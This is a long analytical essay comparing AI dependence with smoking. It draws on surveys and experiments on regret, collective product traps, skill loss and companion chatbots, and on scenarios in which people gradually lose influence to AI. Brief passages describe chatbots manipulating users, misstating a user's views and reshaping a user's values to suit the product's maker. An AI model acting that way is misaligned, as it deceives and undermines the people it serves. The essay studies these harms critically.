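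The damage people do to their future selves is called an internality, and it gives governments a reason to act that Becker and Murphy's theory rules out. Gruber notes in *Smoking's 'Internalities'* that the traditional model suggests the best cigarette tax might be lower than the one in force in 1995. Gruber and Köszegi put the internalities at about $30 a pack, about 100 times the estimated cost to other people. They calculated that even a modest bias towards the present would justify raising the tax by at least a dollar.

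Their data could not distinguish between the two theories, since both predict that smokers react to future prices. Levy and colleagues likewise conclude that no test clearly separates the theories. A government that taxes cigarettes for smokers' own good therefore relies partly on other evidence, including what smokers say about themselves.

### Do smokers endorse their habit?

In *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004), Fong, Hammond and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 adult smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. About 90% agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started, and the figure was nearly the same in each country. In later surveys of American smokers, the share was between roughly 70% and 90%.

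Few products would do so badly, but regret does not prove that the original choice was irrational. Levy and colleagues describe a theory in which people do not know how easily they become addicted until they try. Some take a reasonable gamble, become addicted and regret it, as a careful investor might regret buying a share that collapsed. Fong and colleagues found more regret among people who thought smoking socially unacceptable, so some regret may reflect other people's disapproval.

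Levy and colleagues mention a study that, without asking about regret, found that higher cigarette taxes raised smokers' own ratings of their well-being but not those of non-smokers. This is hard to reconcile with the view that smokers were already choosing what was best for them. Together with the failed plans to quit, it is strong evidence that many smokers do not endorse their habit, so a liberal can support measures that help them stop.

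### Do AI users endorse theirs?

People get a lot from AI. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information, 38% of those with jobs use them for work, and about one in ten use them for emotional support. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which most users were generally positive. Users said chatbots had helped them learn new things, make something better than they could have made alone, and get better advice than friends or family might have given them.

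Many of the same users had misgivings. In the Elon poll, 51% said they felt lazy or were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% had felt manipulated. These numbers are large, but they don't measure regret, because someone can feel lazy about using a chatbot and still not want to give it up.

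There is little evidence on whether AI users regret their use or want to cut down. No large survey of them seems to have included Fong and colleagues' question, whether they would start again. The Reddit posts about failed attempts to cut down cannot show how common the problem is.

There is some evidence that people can cut down. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* describes a 2026 survey by its parent company, Future, in which heavy daily use of chatbots had fallen 31% in a year. People who avoided AI cited worries about becoming too dependent, privacy, and a preference for human contact among their reasons. In the Elon poll, the share of American adults who had used a chatbot in the past week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%, but both results could be right, since more people may be using AI while fewer use it heavily. If worried users can simply use AI less, they are in a better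 position than most smokers.

Students may be in a worse position. In *Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked*, Hale (2026) reports that students feel pressured to use AI and that many would ban it if they could. But a student who wants a ban may not regret using AI, since it can be sensible to use it while wishing that nobody had it.

A useful survey would ask people who have used AI for several years whether they would start again, whether they have tried to cut down, and whether they succeeded. It would ask people who have stopped the same questions. If their answers resembled smokers' answers, the liberal defence of AI dependence would be much weaker.

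### Lost skills and lost power

Sharma and colleagues argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those judgements. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation can still get where they want to go. Sharma and colleagues therefore disagree with some people who worry about AI and treat any loss of skill as an injury.

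By that test, Ruth can forget how to format a lease without losing anything important. It would be more serious if she forgot how to tell whether a tenant's excuse is believable, because she needs that skill to treat tenants as she thinks they deserve. Drivers who use satellite navigation also still choose their destination, whereas Ruth's chatbot has begun to recommend who gets the flat.

People can also lose power without losing any skill. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but, short of time, asks an AI to write a comment to the planners. If the comment misstates the person's view, the person has acted against their own values, even though they could have written a better comment themselves.

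A skill may also matter as insurance. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, then brought it back in 2015, partly in case satellite navigation failed or was attacked. The navy needed only some officers who could do it. Societies could likewise keep a few people practised in many tasks without expecting everyone to do them unaided, though choosing the tasks might be harder.

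### When people come to want the dependence

Regret is a useful test only if people can still judge the habit. Nicotine makes smokers want cigarettes but does not persuade them that lung cancer is harmless, so they can dislike smoking and still continue. An AI adviser that people consult about everything could change the standards by which they judge it.

Suppose Ruth once believed that a tenant in trouble deserved a hearing. After five years of the chatbot's recommendations, she thinks that hard-luck stories waste time and that it is fairer to treat every case by formula. She has no regrets and sincerely says she would start using it again.

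Becker and Murphy's theory is of little help here because it assumes that people's underlying preferences stay the same while their stock of past consumption changes. Gruber and Köszegi judge smokers' welfare by their long-term preferences, but Ruth's long-term preferences have changed. Sharma and colleagues ask whether her judgements are true to her deeper values, but if those values have changed too, her new judgements match them. Her ratings of the chatbot would not help either, because she would sincerely rate it highly.

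Siding with the earlier Ruth would be too simple, because people's values change when they study, marry or have children, and few would say that all these changes injured them. But siding with the later Ruth would excuse any influence that changed people so thoroughly that they no longer objected to it. The philosopher Jon Elster made a related point in *Sour Grapes* (1983), using the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox's contentment is a poor guide to whether he would be better off with grapes.

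It is more promising to ask how the change came about. If Ruth had argued with colleagues, seen how tenants fared and decided that formulas were fairer, the new view would be hers in the ordinary way. The view is more suspect if she never noticed it forming, heard no other side, and got it from a product whose maker gained from her agreement. Sharma and colleagues compare the slow version of this to how people "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. Informed consent also matters, and Ruth agreed only to have her emails tidied.

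A trial period without the chatbot could provide some evidence. If Ruth handled applications herself for three months and then returned to the chatbot with the same opinions, it would be harder to claim that the chatbot had been doing her thinking for her. But three months might be too short to revive old habits of attention, and she might go back only because using it is easier.

Liberals have good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know which of Ruth's values are really hers. If officials could overrule contented people for having the wrong values, they would have a dangerous power, and Wortham's complaint about the treatment of smokers would apply to far more of life.

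Mill did set one limit on what adults may choose. He thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person uses his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Ruth has done nothing so drastic, and as long as she can realistically go back to choosing tenants herself, a liberal can leave the decision to her. Whether she can go back depends partly on her memory and confidence, and partly on her competitors. If rival offices have adopted AI and cut their fees, her landlords may not pay for the extra hour.

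## The view that the harm is collective and quitting alone does not help

Suppose Ruth decides that she has delegated too much and goes back to choosing tenants herself. She works an extra hour a day and raises her fee a little to cover it. A competing office lets its chatbot choose, charges less and answers landlords within minutes. Over two years, most of her landlords move there. Their tenants still get courteous letters that nobody has thought about, now from the other office.

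On this view, dependence on AI is like a football match where the people in the front rows have stood up. Everyone behind them has to stand too, and soon the whole crowd has sore legs and no better view than before, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the match. Smoking is the wrong model because a smoker benefits from quitting alone. His risk of lung cancer falls whether or not his neighbours quit, and their habit does him little harm apart from secondhand smoke.

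### Why refusers lose out

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to press firms, governments and individuals to adopt AI. Firms would face pressure to hand over decisions as well as routine work. If AI comes to make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, a firm that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. So Ruth could lose landlords even if she kept using AI, just by starting to read the chatbot's recommendations properly again.

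Human work is also harder to expand. It takes years to train a good lettings agent, while another copy of an AI system needs only the computing power to run it. Employers must also give people a minimum wage and safe conditions, obligations they don't have to software. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer learn it. If Ruth changes her mind in ten years, she may not find anyone to hire who knows how to judge an applicant.

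Governments also compete with each other. A state that relies on people for defence and economic planning may fall behind states that hand more of this work to AI, so even leaders who distrust the technology have a reason to adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues also mention an appeal that has little to do with rivals, which is that AI systems will not take bribes or build up power of their own as long as the government can control them.

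If much of a society's conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid AI will find it harder to take part. Some of what is said and made might become impossible to follow without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

This can happen without anyone changing their mind. If three of ten lettings offices refuse AI on principle and close because they lose their clients, all the remaining offices will use it.

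This is a forecast, and it holds only if AI becomes good enough that doing without it is a serious handicap. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. Most firms were also managing without AI quite recently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports, from a US Census Bureau survey, that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, which were probably under much more pressure to use AI than most other firms.

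### Firms that can see the problem

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which firms adopt AI even though they can see that doing so will hurt them all. Each firm saves money by replacing workers with AI. But workers are also customers, and when they lose their wages, every firm in the industry sells less.

Under the illustrative figures that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use, a firm that pays a worker $100 for a task can have AI do it for $30 and save $70. The worker who loses the job makes up 30% of the wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that cut the job bears only $3.50 of that loss.

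Some tasks are harder to hand to AI than others, so each firm automates until the next task would cost $66.50 to convert, which is its saving minus its own share of the lost sales. The ten firms together would do best to stop when the next task would cost $35. Each therefore automates nearly twice as much as is best for the group, and owners lose money along with workers. A firm with no competitors would bear the whole $35 in lost sales, so it would stop at a conversion cost of $35.

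In this model, each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so a voluntary pact to limit automation would fail. The result depends on laid-off workers staying poorer. If they all found equally well-paid work, firms would lose no sales and have no reason to regret automating. The model also covers only money, so it shows how firms could knowingly do something that hurts them all, but not that people would lose influence over their institutions.

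### The product market trap

Consumers can be similarly stuck in a product market trap, where they use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* to explain social media.

Economists usually estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a product while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison if other people's use makes life worse for people who don't use the product. To find out whether a product benefits its users, they compare using it with living in a world where nobody has it.

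An invented example shows how the two measures can give different results. The Bakers and the Shahs each have a daughter in the same class, and the girls are competing for one scholarship. Suppose a girl who does her homework with AI loses 4 points because she learns less. If only one girl uses it, she also gains 6 points from getting ahead in marks, and her rival loses 6. If both use it, neither gets ahead. The table shows how each family fares compared with a world without AI.

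| Who uses AI | The Bakers | The Shahs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither family | 0 | 0 |
| Only the Bakers | +2 | −6 |
| Only the Shahs | −6 | +2 |
| Both families | −4 | −4 |

If the Shahs don't use AI, the Bakers do better by using it, at +2 instead of 0. If the Shahs do use it, the Bakers still do better by using it, at −4 instead of −6. The Shahs face the same choice, so both families use AI and each ends up at −4. If the Bakers then quit alone, they fall to −6. If both families quit, each returns to 0.

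By the usual measure, AI is worth 2 points to the Bakers, the amount they would lose by giving it up alone. But they are 4 points worse off than they would be in a world without AI. They are well informed and have plenty of self-control, so neither ignorance nor addiction explains their position. They would not regret their choice either. If they were asked whether they would start using AI again, as researchers asked smokers about cigarettes, they would truthfully say yes, because the Shahs have it. A survey about regret alone would therefore not detect this harm.

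The problem is easier to solve if getting ahead gains a family only 3 points, while falling behind still loses it 6. A family that used AI while the other abstained would then end up at −1, so neither would want to go first, although each would still follow the other. Two families who trusted each other could agree to abstain, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. In the original version, both would be tempted to break it, so they would need someone, such as the school, to enforce it.

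### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues looked for such a trap in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked active TikTok users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students stayed on. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was higher than an amount they had said they would accept. Students had a reason to answer honestly, since asking for too much could lose them a deal they wanted. TikTok users wanted $55 on average, and Instagram users wanted $47.

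The researchers then described a mass deactivation at the student's university. One randomly chosen student would decide whether all participating students, themselves included, left the platform for four weeks. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so the chooser did not have to worry about harming them. Students could ask for money to accept the deactivation or give up money to make it happen. On average, TikTok users would have paid $24 to make it happen, and Instagram users $6.

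By the reasoning in the Bakers' example, the $55 people wanted and the $24 they would pay add up to the cost of being without TikTok while everyone else has it. That total, $79, is more than TikTok first seemed to be worth.

Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, so many users were not in a trap. The case is much clearer for TikTok, because the median Instagram user wanted to keep the platform. Non-users were even more likely to want the platforms gone, with 83% willing to pay to get others off TikTok and 56% to get them off Instagram.

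To check whether students simply disliked phones or big technology companies, Bursztyn and colleagues also ran the same experiment with map apps, which people use mostly for their own convenience. Users wanted money to give up maps alone, and they still wanted money to accept everyone giving them up. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy paper about the same experiments, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without map apps.

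Among students who used a platform but wished it did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying on it, given by 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users. But 33% of the TikTok users mentioned addiction or poor self-control, so a product can be addictive, as cigarettes are, and also keep people using it because they fear missing out.

Students might not have kept a promise to quit TikTok together. Even when they imagined that the researchers had already asked everyone else at their university to deactivate, they wanted $39 to deactivate their own accounts. They seem to have faced the harder version of the Bakers' problem, in which each person wants the others to leave but is tempted to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few who still have access.

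The mass deactivation never took place because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Only 57% of the active TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Most participants were women, and four weeks without an app is very different from a world without it. The wording of the question also mattered a lot. When researchers asked TikTok users directly, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, compared with the 60% who would have paid for a month without it on campus.

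People may also object to the pace of change more than to the product. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. Someone could likewise be glad to have AI but wish that everyone could adopt it more slowly.

### Parents who would rather no student had it

Social media is valuable mainly because other people use it, while a chatbot is useful even if nobody else uses it. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) tested whether people feel the same pressure over AI. Their main experiments involved about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

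The researchers offered parents the chance of a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Parents said how much cash they would give up to get it if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The amount rose by an average of $1.83 for every additional ten percentage points of teenagers using AI, or about $11 between 20% and 80%, an increase of more than 60%.

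Some parents, chosen at random, also read that students who had used a chatbot for a semester scored nearly 20% lower on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it. On average, these parents thought unrestricted AI would harm students' reasoning, while the others thought it would help. Yet the two groups offered almost the same amount for the subscription.

The warning did affect what parents wanted for all students. Bursztyn and colleagues found that 57% of parents who had read the warning would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of those who had not.

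The Bakers would react in much the same way. If a warning convinced them that their daughter loses 5 points by using AI, rather than 4, they would have more reason to want it gone from the school. But as long as the Shahs used it, she would still lose 6 by abstaining. The Bakers would quit alone only if a warning convinced them that she loses more than 6 by using it. In a later experiment, the researchers gave parents a much stronger warning, based on a report that the risks of AI in education might outweigh the benefits. This did reduce what parents offered, but they still offered more when more of their child's peers used AI.

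Parents might have taken other families' use of AI as a sign that it is good. To test this, the researchers told some parents that 40% of local teenagers used AI and others that 80% did. The higher figure had no clear effect on parents' opinion of AI or on whether they wanted a ban. In another follow-up, with about 200 parents, most said that a child without AI would be at a disadvantage, and that they would not let their child use AI if the child's peers did not. If they meant it, these parents are in the easier version of the Bakers' problem, in which an agreement could hold.

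The researchers asked parents who wanted a ban why they let their own child use AI. The most common kind of answer was fear of falling behind, but only about 20% mentioned it.

The results come with several other reservations:

- Parents came from an online panel, and only those who understood how the offers worked could continue. According to an earlier version of the study, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, 49.9% passed this check.
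- Each parent in the main experiment saw all four levels of AI use, which may have prompted them to raise their offers. When 186 parents each saw only one level, the average rose from $17.98 to $26.02, or about 45%.
- Saying yes to a world without AI cost parents nothing. The college students had to consider giving up money to get rid of TikTok.
- A warning a few lines long moved support for a ban by 13 percentage points, so these opinions could easily move again as schools adapt or new evidence appears.

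The experiments also covered only schooling, where peer pressure may be unusually strong because students compete for grades and university places. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) provides a little evidence from outside schooling. In its online experiment, choosing AI over human expertise made people's regret stronger, but less so when the researchers presented AI as the usual choice. This suggests that people care about fitting in as well as keeping up. People might therefore feel less regret about using AI simply because it has become common, which is another reason not to rely on regret alone.

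### When falling behind means missing a real benefit

People who refuse a useful technology also fall behind. A farmer who kept ploughing with horses while the neighbours bought tractors would have struggled to match their prices, but that alone does not mean tractors trapped farmers. People who fall behind without AI may not be trapped by it either.

In the Bakers' example, suppose that AI helps the girls learn, adding 3 points for each of them instead of taking away 4. If both girls use it, both families are at +3. If the Bakers quit alone, they still drop to −6, so they feel intense pressure to keep up. But if both families quit, both fall from +3 to 0. Quitting alone leaves a family worse off whether AI helps the girls or harms them, so that loss isn't evidence of a trap. To tell whether there is one, we have to ask what would happen if everyone quit.

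Parents seem to make this distinction. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 202 parents about an AI tutor that guides students through a problem and an app that solves maths problems for them. Parents' offers for both products rose by similar amounts with peer use, but 56% wanted to ban the app and 39% wanted to ban the tutor.

Many firms also gain something real from AI. Imas, one of the economists who ran the experiments with parents, wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that national productivity figures were showing signs of gains from AI. Until then, those gains had appeared mostly in studies of particular workplaces. If firms produce more with the same effort, they are doing more than taking customers from each other. Some of Ruth's lost business would go to a rival that offered landlords a cheaper and faster service.

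A useful tool might still leave everyone worse off. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models people who work in pairs and share the results. Each can do their part themselves, give it to AI or do nothing. AI saves effort, but its work gets worse as more people use it, because developers train new models on the output of earlier ones.

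With the numbers Baumann and colleagues use for work people care about, each person gets 2.5 points when everyone does their own work. Once AI is available, half end up using it and the average falls to 2.25, but no one could do better by quitting alone. For chores people would otherwise skip, such as transcribing recordings, AI leaves everyone better off. But people who get used to AI for chores may then use it for work where it does harm, much as Ruth went from using it to tidy emails to using it to choose tenants. All of this assumes that AI gets worse as it spreads, but so far AI models have improved quickly as their use has grown.

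Asking people whether they would prefer a world without AI can reveal only harms they already recognise. If prosperity hides the loss of human influence, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people might want to keep AI for themselves and for everyone else, as the students did with maps. In that case, their answers would not be reassuring about AI, even though the students' answers are reassuring about maps.

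The collective view also fits some kinds of AI dependence better than others. Someone attached to an AI companion is not competing with anyone, so quitting alone could help, as it helps a smoker. It would help less if their friends had also got used to confiding in chatbots and were harder to reach.

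## Whether the damage can be measured as smoking's was

Ruth's fading judgement and the Bakers' lost points are invented. Lung cancer deaths were real, but researchers needed years to show that smoking caused them. Their methods are a standard for judging the evidence on AI.

### How researchers showed that smoking kills

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others blamed car exhaust, dust from tarred roads, or tobacco. The growth in smoking proved little by itself, since traffic had grown too.

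The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill looked for stronger evidence in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950). Their interviewers asked 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals about their smoking. For each one, they also questioned a patient of the same sex and about the same age who did not have cancer, usually in the same hospital.

Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. Both numbers are small because smoking was so common. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that about 80% of British men smoked in 1950. Among the smokers, the men with lung cancer also smoked more. Of these men, 26% had recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the other smokers.

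The interviewers nearly always knew who was supposed to have cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. Those patients reported smoking about as much as other people without the disease, so the interviewers' beliefs had not distorted the answers.

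Lung cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the patients had started smoking before they fell ill. Doll and Hill also could not think of anything else that would make someone smoke and then cause lung cancer 20 to 50 years later.

Doll and Hill then questioned 40,701 British doctors about their smoking and waited to see who died. Researchers followed these doctors for 50 years, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, but a pattern was clear within the first five. In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, Hill gave these death rates:

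| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 doctors a year | Rate compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 times |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 times |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 times |

Doctors who smoked more had more disease, a pattern called a dose-response relation. If car exhaust were the real cause, doctors who smoked more would also have had to breathe more exhaust, in roughly the same proportion.

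In 1962 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, brought together ten scientists to review the evidence on smoking. He chose them from about 150 who had taken no public position on the subject, after letting several organisations, including the tobacco industry's institute, veto any name. The committee had seven studies that followed people over time. Smokers died of lung cancer more often than non-smokers in all seven, and at 10.8 times the rate on average, as Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006) recount in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. Attempts to give animals lung tumours with tobacco smoke had mostly failed. The committee still concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, because the evidence from people was so strong.

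The committee was more cautious about weaker links. Smokers died of cancer of the oesophagus at 3.4 times the rate of non-smokers, and of bladder cancer at 1.9 times the rate, but the committee called neither link causal. Scientists have since established that smoking causes both. The committee's caution guarded against false alarms but delayed recognition of smaller harms, which matters for AI because the effects researchers have measured so far are mostly modest.

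### Bradford Hill's considerations

In his lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that one thing causes another. Scientists who study disease still use them.

| Consideration | What to ask | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the disease among exposed people? | Heavy smokers died at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers |
| Consistency | Do different researchers and methods agree? | 36 studies of two different kinds agreed |
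| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one disease in particular? | Smoking raised lung cancer far more than other causes of death |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | People smoked for decades before falling ill |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Death rates rose with the number of cigarettes |
| Plausibility | Can biology explain it? | Substances in smoke caused cancer on animals' skin |
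| Coherence | Does it fit what else we know? | Lung cancer spread as smoking did, mainly among men |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | People who quit had lower risks than those who carried on |
| Analogy | Do similar things cause similar harm? | Hill's example was thalidomide, which made doctors warier of other drugs in pregnancy |

Hill meant the nine to help answer one question, "is there any other way of explaining the set of facts before us". He did not mean them as a checklist. None can prove a cause, and he thought none was indispensable.

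Hill put the strength of an association first because a large effect is hard to explain away. Smokers died of coronary thrombosis at up to twice the rate of non-smokers. Hill thought smoking was probably to blame, but he could imagine that the cause was smokers exercising less or eating worse. But any other cause of a tenfold difference would have to be so closely tied to smoking that researchers should easily have noticed it.

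Doll and Hill could not randomly assign people to smoke for forty years, but AI researchers can give a chatbot to a random half of a group of volunteers for an afternoon. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in everything else, so even a small difference between them afterward can be good evidence that the chatbot caused it.

### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States. Randomly chosen participants could consult GPT-5 while they worked through a set of problems. The researchers had already given the chatbot the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?" After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could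 skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Task | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The top row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions. But someone bad at fractions could pass by copying from the chatbot. They excluded 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

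When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they tested everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment, which also began with a test, gives better evidence that people became less persistent, but it was the smallest of the three, with 168 people in the final analysis, and it counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

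How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked it for answers. That group solved 65% of the final problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost as many as people who never had AI. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because participants chose how to use the chatbot, and less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers.

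Liu and colleagues suggest that after a chatbot has finished a task in seconds, doing the next one unaided feels slower and harder than it used to. If so, each use would make the next more tempting. But participants did the final problems right after losing the chatbot, and nobody tested them again the next day, so some may only have been annoyed or briefly out of practice.

Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment. The results support one early step in that argument, that relying on AI can make people less able or willing to act without it. But an experiment with fractions provides no evidence about whether people then lose influence over firms and governments.

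### Losing a skill and never learning it

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, review what psychologists know about handing mental work to machines. They distinguish between failing to acquire a skill because AI does the practice, losing a skill through disuse, and losing basic mental abilities such as attention and working memory. Training designed to improve those basic abilities barely changes them, so the researchers think AI may not erode them much either, though they do not rule it out over decades or in young children.

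Studies may detect the loss of a skill more easily than the failure to learn one. Ruth judged tenants for years before she had a chatbot. If she is out of practice, researchers could compare her decisions with her old ones, and she might recover her skill by using it. Suppose she hires Dev, who is 22 and has only ever approved the chatbot's recommendations. Comparing Dev with his earlier self would show no decline, because he had no skill to lose. Researchers would have to compare him with people who learned the job without AI, and there may eventually be few of them.

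In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied Turkish high-school mathematics classes. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot that would solve the problems for them, some with a tutor version that gave hints written by teachers, and some without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The ordinary chatbot had helped students during practice, so they could easily have thought they were learning more.

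An experiment with undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, through an ordinary ChatGPT account. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 63% and the others 56.3%.

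That is a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much scores typically vary. On the five-question test, it amounts to about one more right answer for every three students. A week later, about three-quarters of the gain remained. Because only 68% of the students who could use AI did, the benefit to those who used it may have been larger.

The two results may differ because the tasks did. Schoolchildren learn to solve equations by solving them, and using the chatbot replaced that practice. The undergraduates had to understand new material. Those with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and most often asked the chatbot to explain things. Some used it mainly to draft their essays. Their essays were better while they had AI, but not a week later, when they had to write without it.

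By Hill's standard of consistency, the evidence does not show that using AI harms learning. It more consistently supports the narrower claim that people learn less when AI does the part of the work they need to practise. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools with an AI assistant, then did substantially worse than others on a test without it. Doll and Hill had to be similarly precise about tobacco, because they found that lung cancer was more closely linked to cigarettes than to pipes.

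Most of this research concerns people who are still learning. The best-known evidence that experienced workers lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, described by Cash and colleagues, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI tool to help spot them. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool.

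If the patients were alike in both periods and the doctors' skill declined, about six in every hundred people examined without AI went home with a growth that the doctor would previously have found. That is more serious than a lower exam mark, and it harms the patient rather than the doctor who relied on AI. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so other changes in those months, such as the kind of patients or how rushed the doctors were, could account for some of the fall. The study needs repeating with such a group before anyone treats the result as settled.

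All these tests take AI away, but people normally have it available. For them, a more practical risk is accepting its mistakes. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania call this "cognitive surrender" and have run experiments on how time pressure and incentives affect it, according to Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026). A similar test for Ruth would count how many of the chatbot's bad recommendations she catches. She might do well in an exam on judging tenants and still catch very few because she no longer reads the recommendations.

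### Companion chatbots and well-being

The evidence on companionship resembles the early evidence on smoking, because researchers have mostly compared people who already use chatbots in different ways rather than run experiments. Some lawsuits blame chatbots for deaths, but the studies usually measure well-being.

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than other users, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and how intensively people used the service. This gap was about as large as the one between single people and everyone else (0.47).

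Overall, more intensive chatbot use went with higher well-being. But among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, the gap in well-being was wider for the most intensive users and for those who confided the most. A dose-response relation like the doctors' may therefore exist for one kind of use but not for chatbots as a whole. Researchers who measure only time would count an hour spent on a comic adventure story and an hour spent confiding in an imaginary partner as the same dose.

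Hill asked of every such link "which is the cart and which the horse", and with chatbots and unhappiness it is hard to tell. People with fewer close friends were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, so unhappiness may lead people to chatbots instead of the other way round. Doll and Hill could dismiss the equivalent possibility for smoking, since nobody starts smoking because of a cancer that appears decades later, but loneliness can easily come before chatbot use.

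Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed up with Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who did had slightly lower well-being at the follow-up. This indirect link between earlier use and later well-being was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations, and there was no clear link apart from it.

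Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which seemed to explain most of the link between heavier use and lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with others, current chatbot use and current well-being in the same survey, so they still could not tell which came first. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the original survey answered the second, and those who dropped out may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

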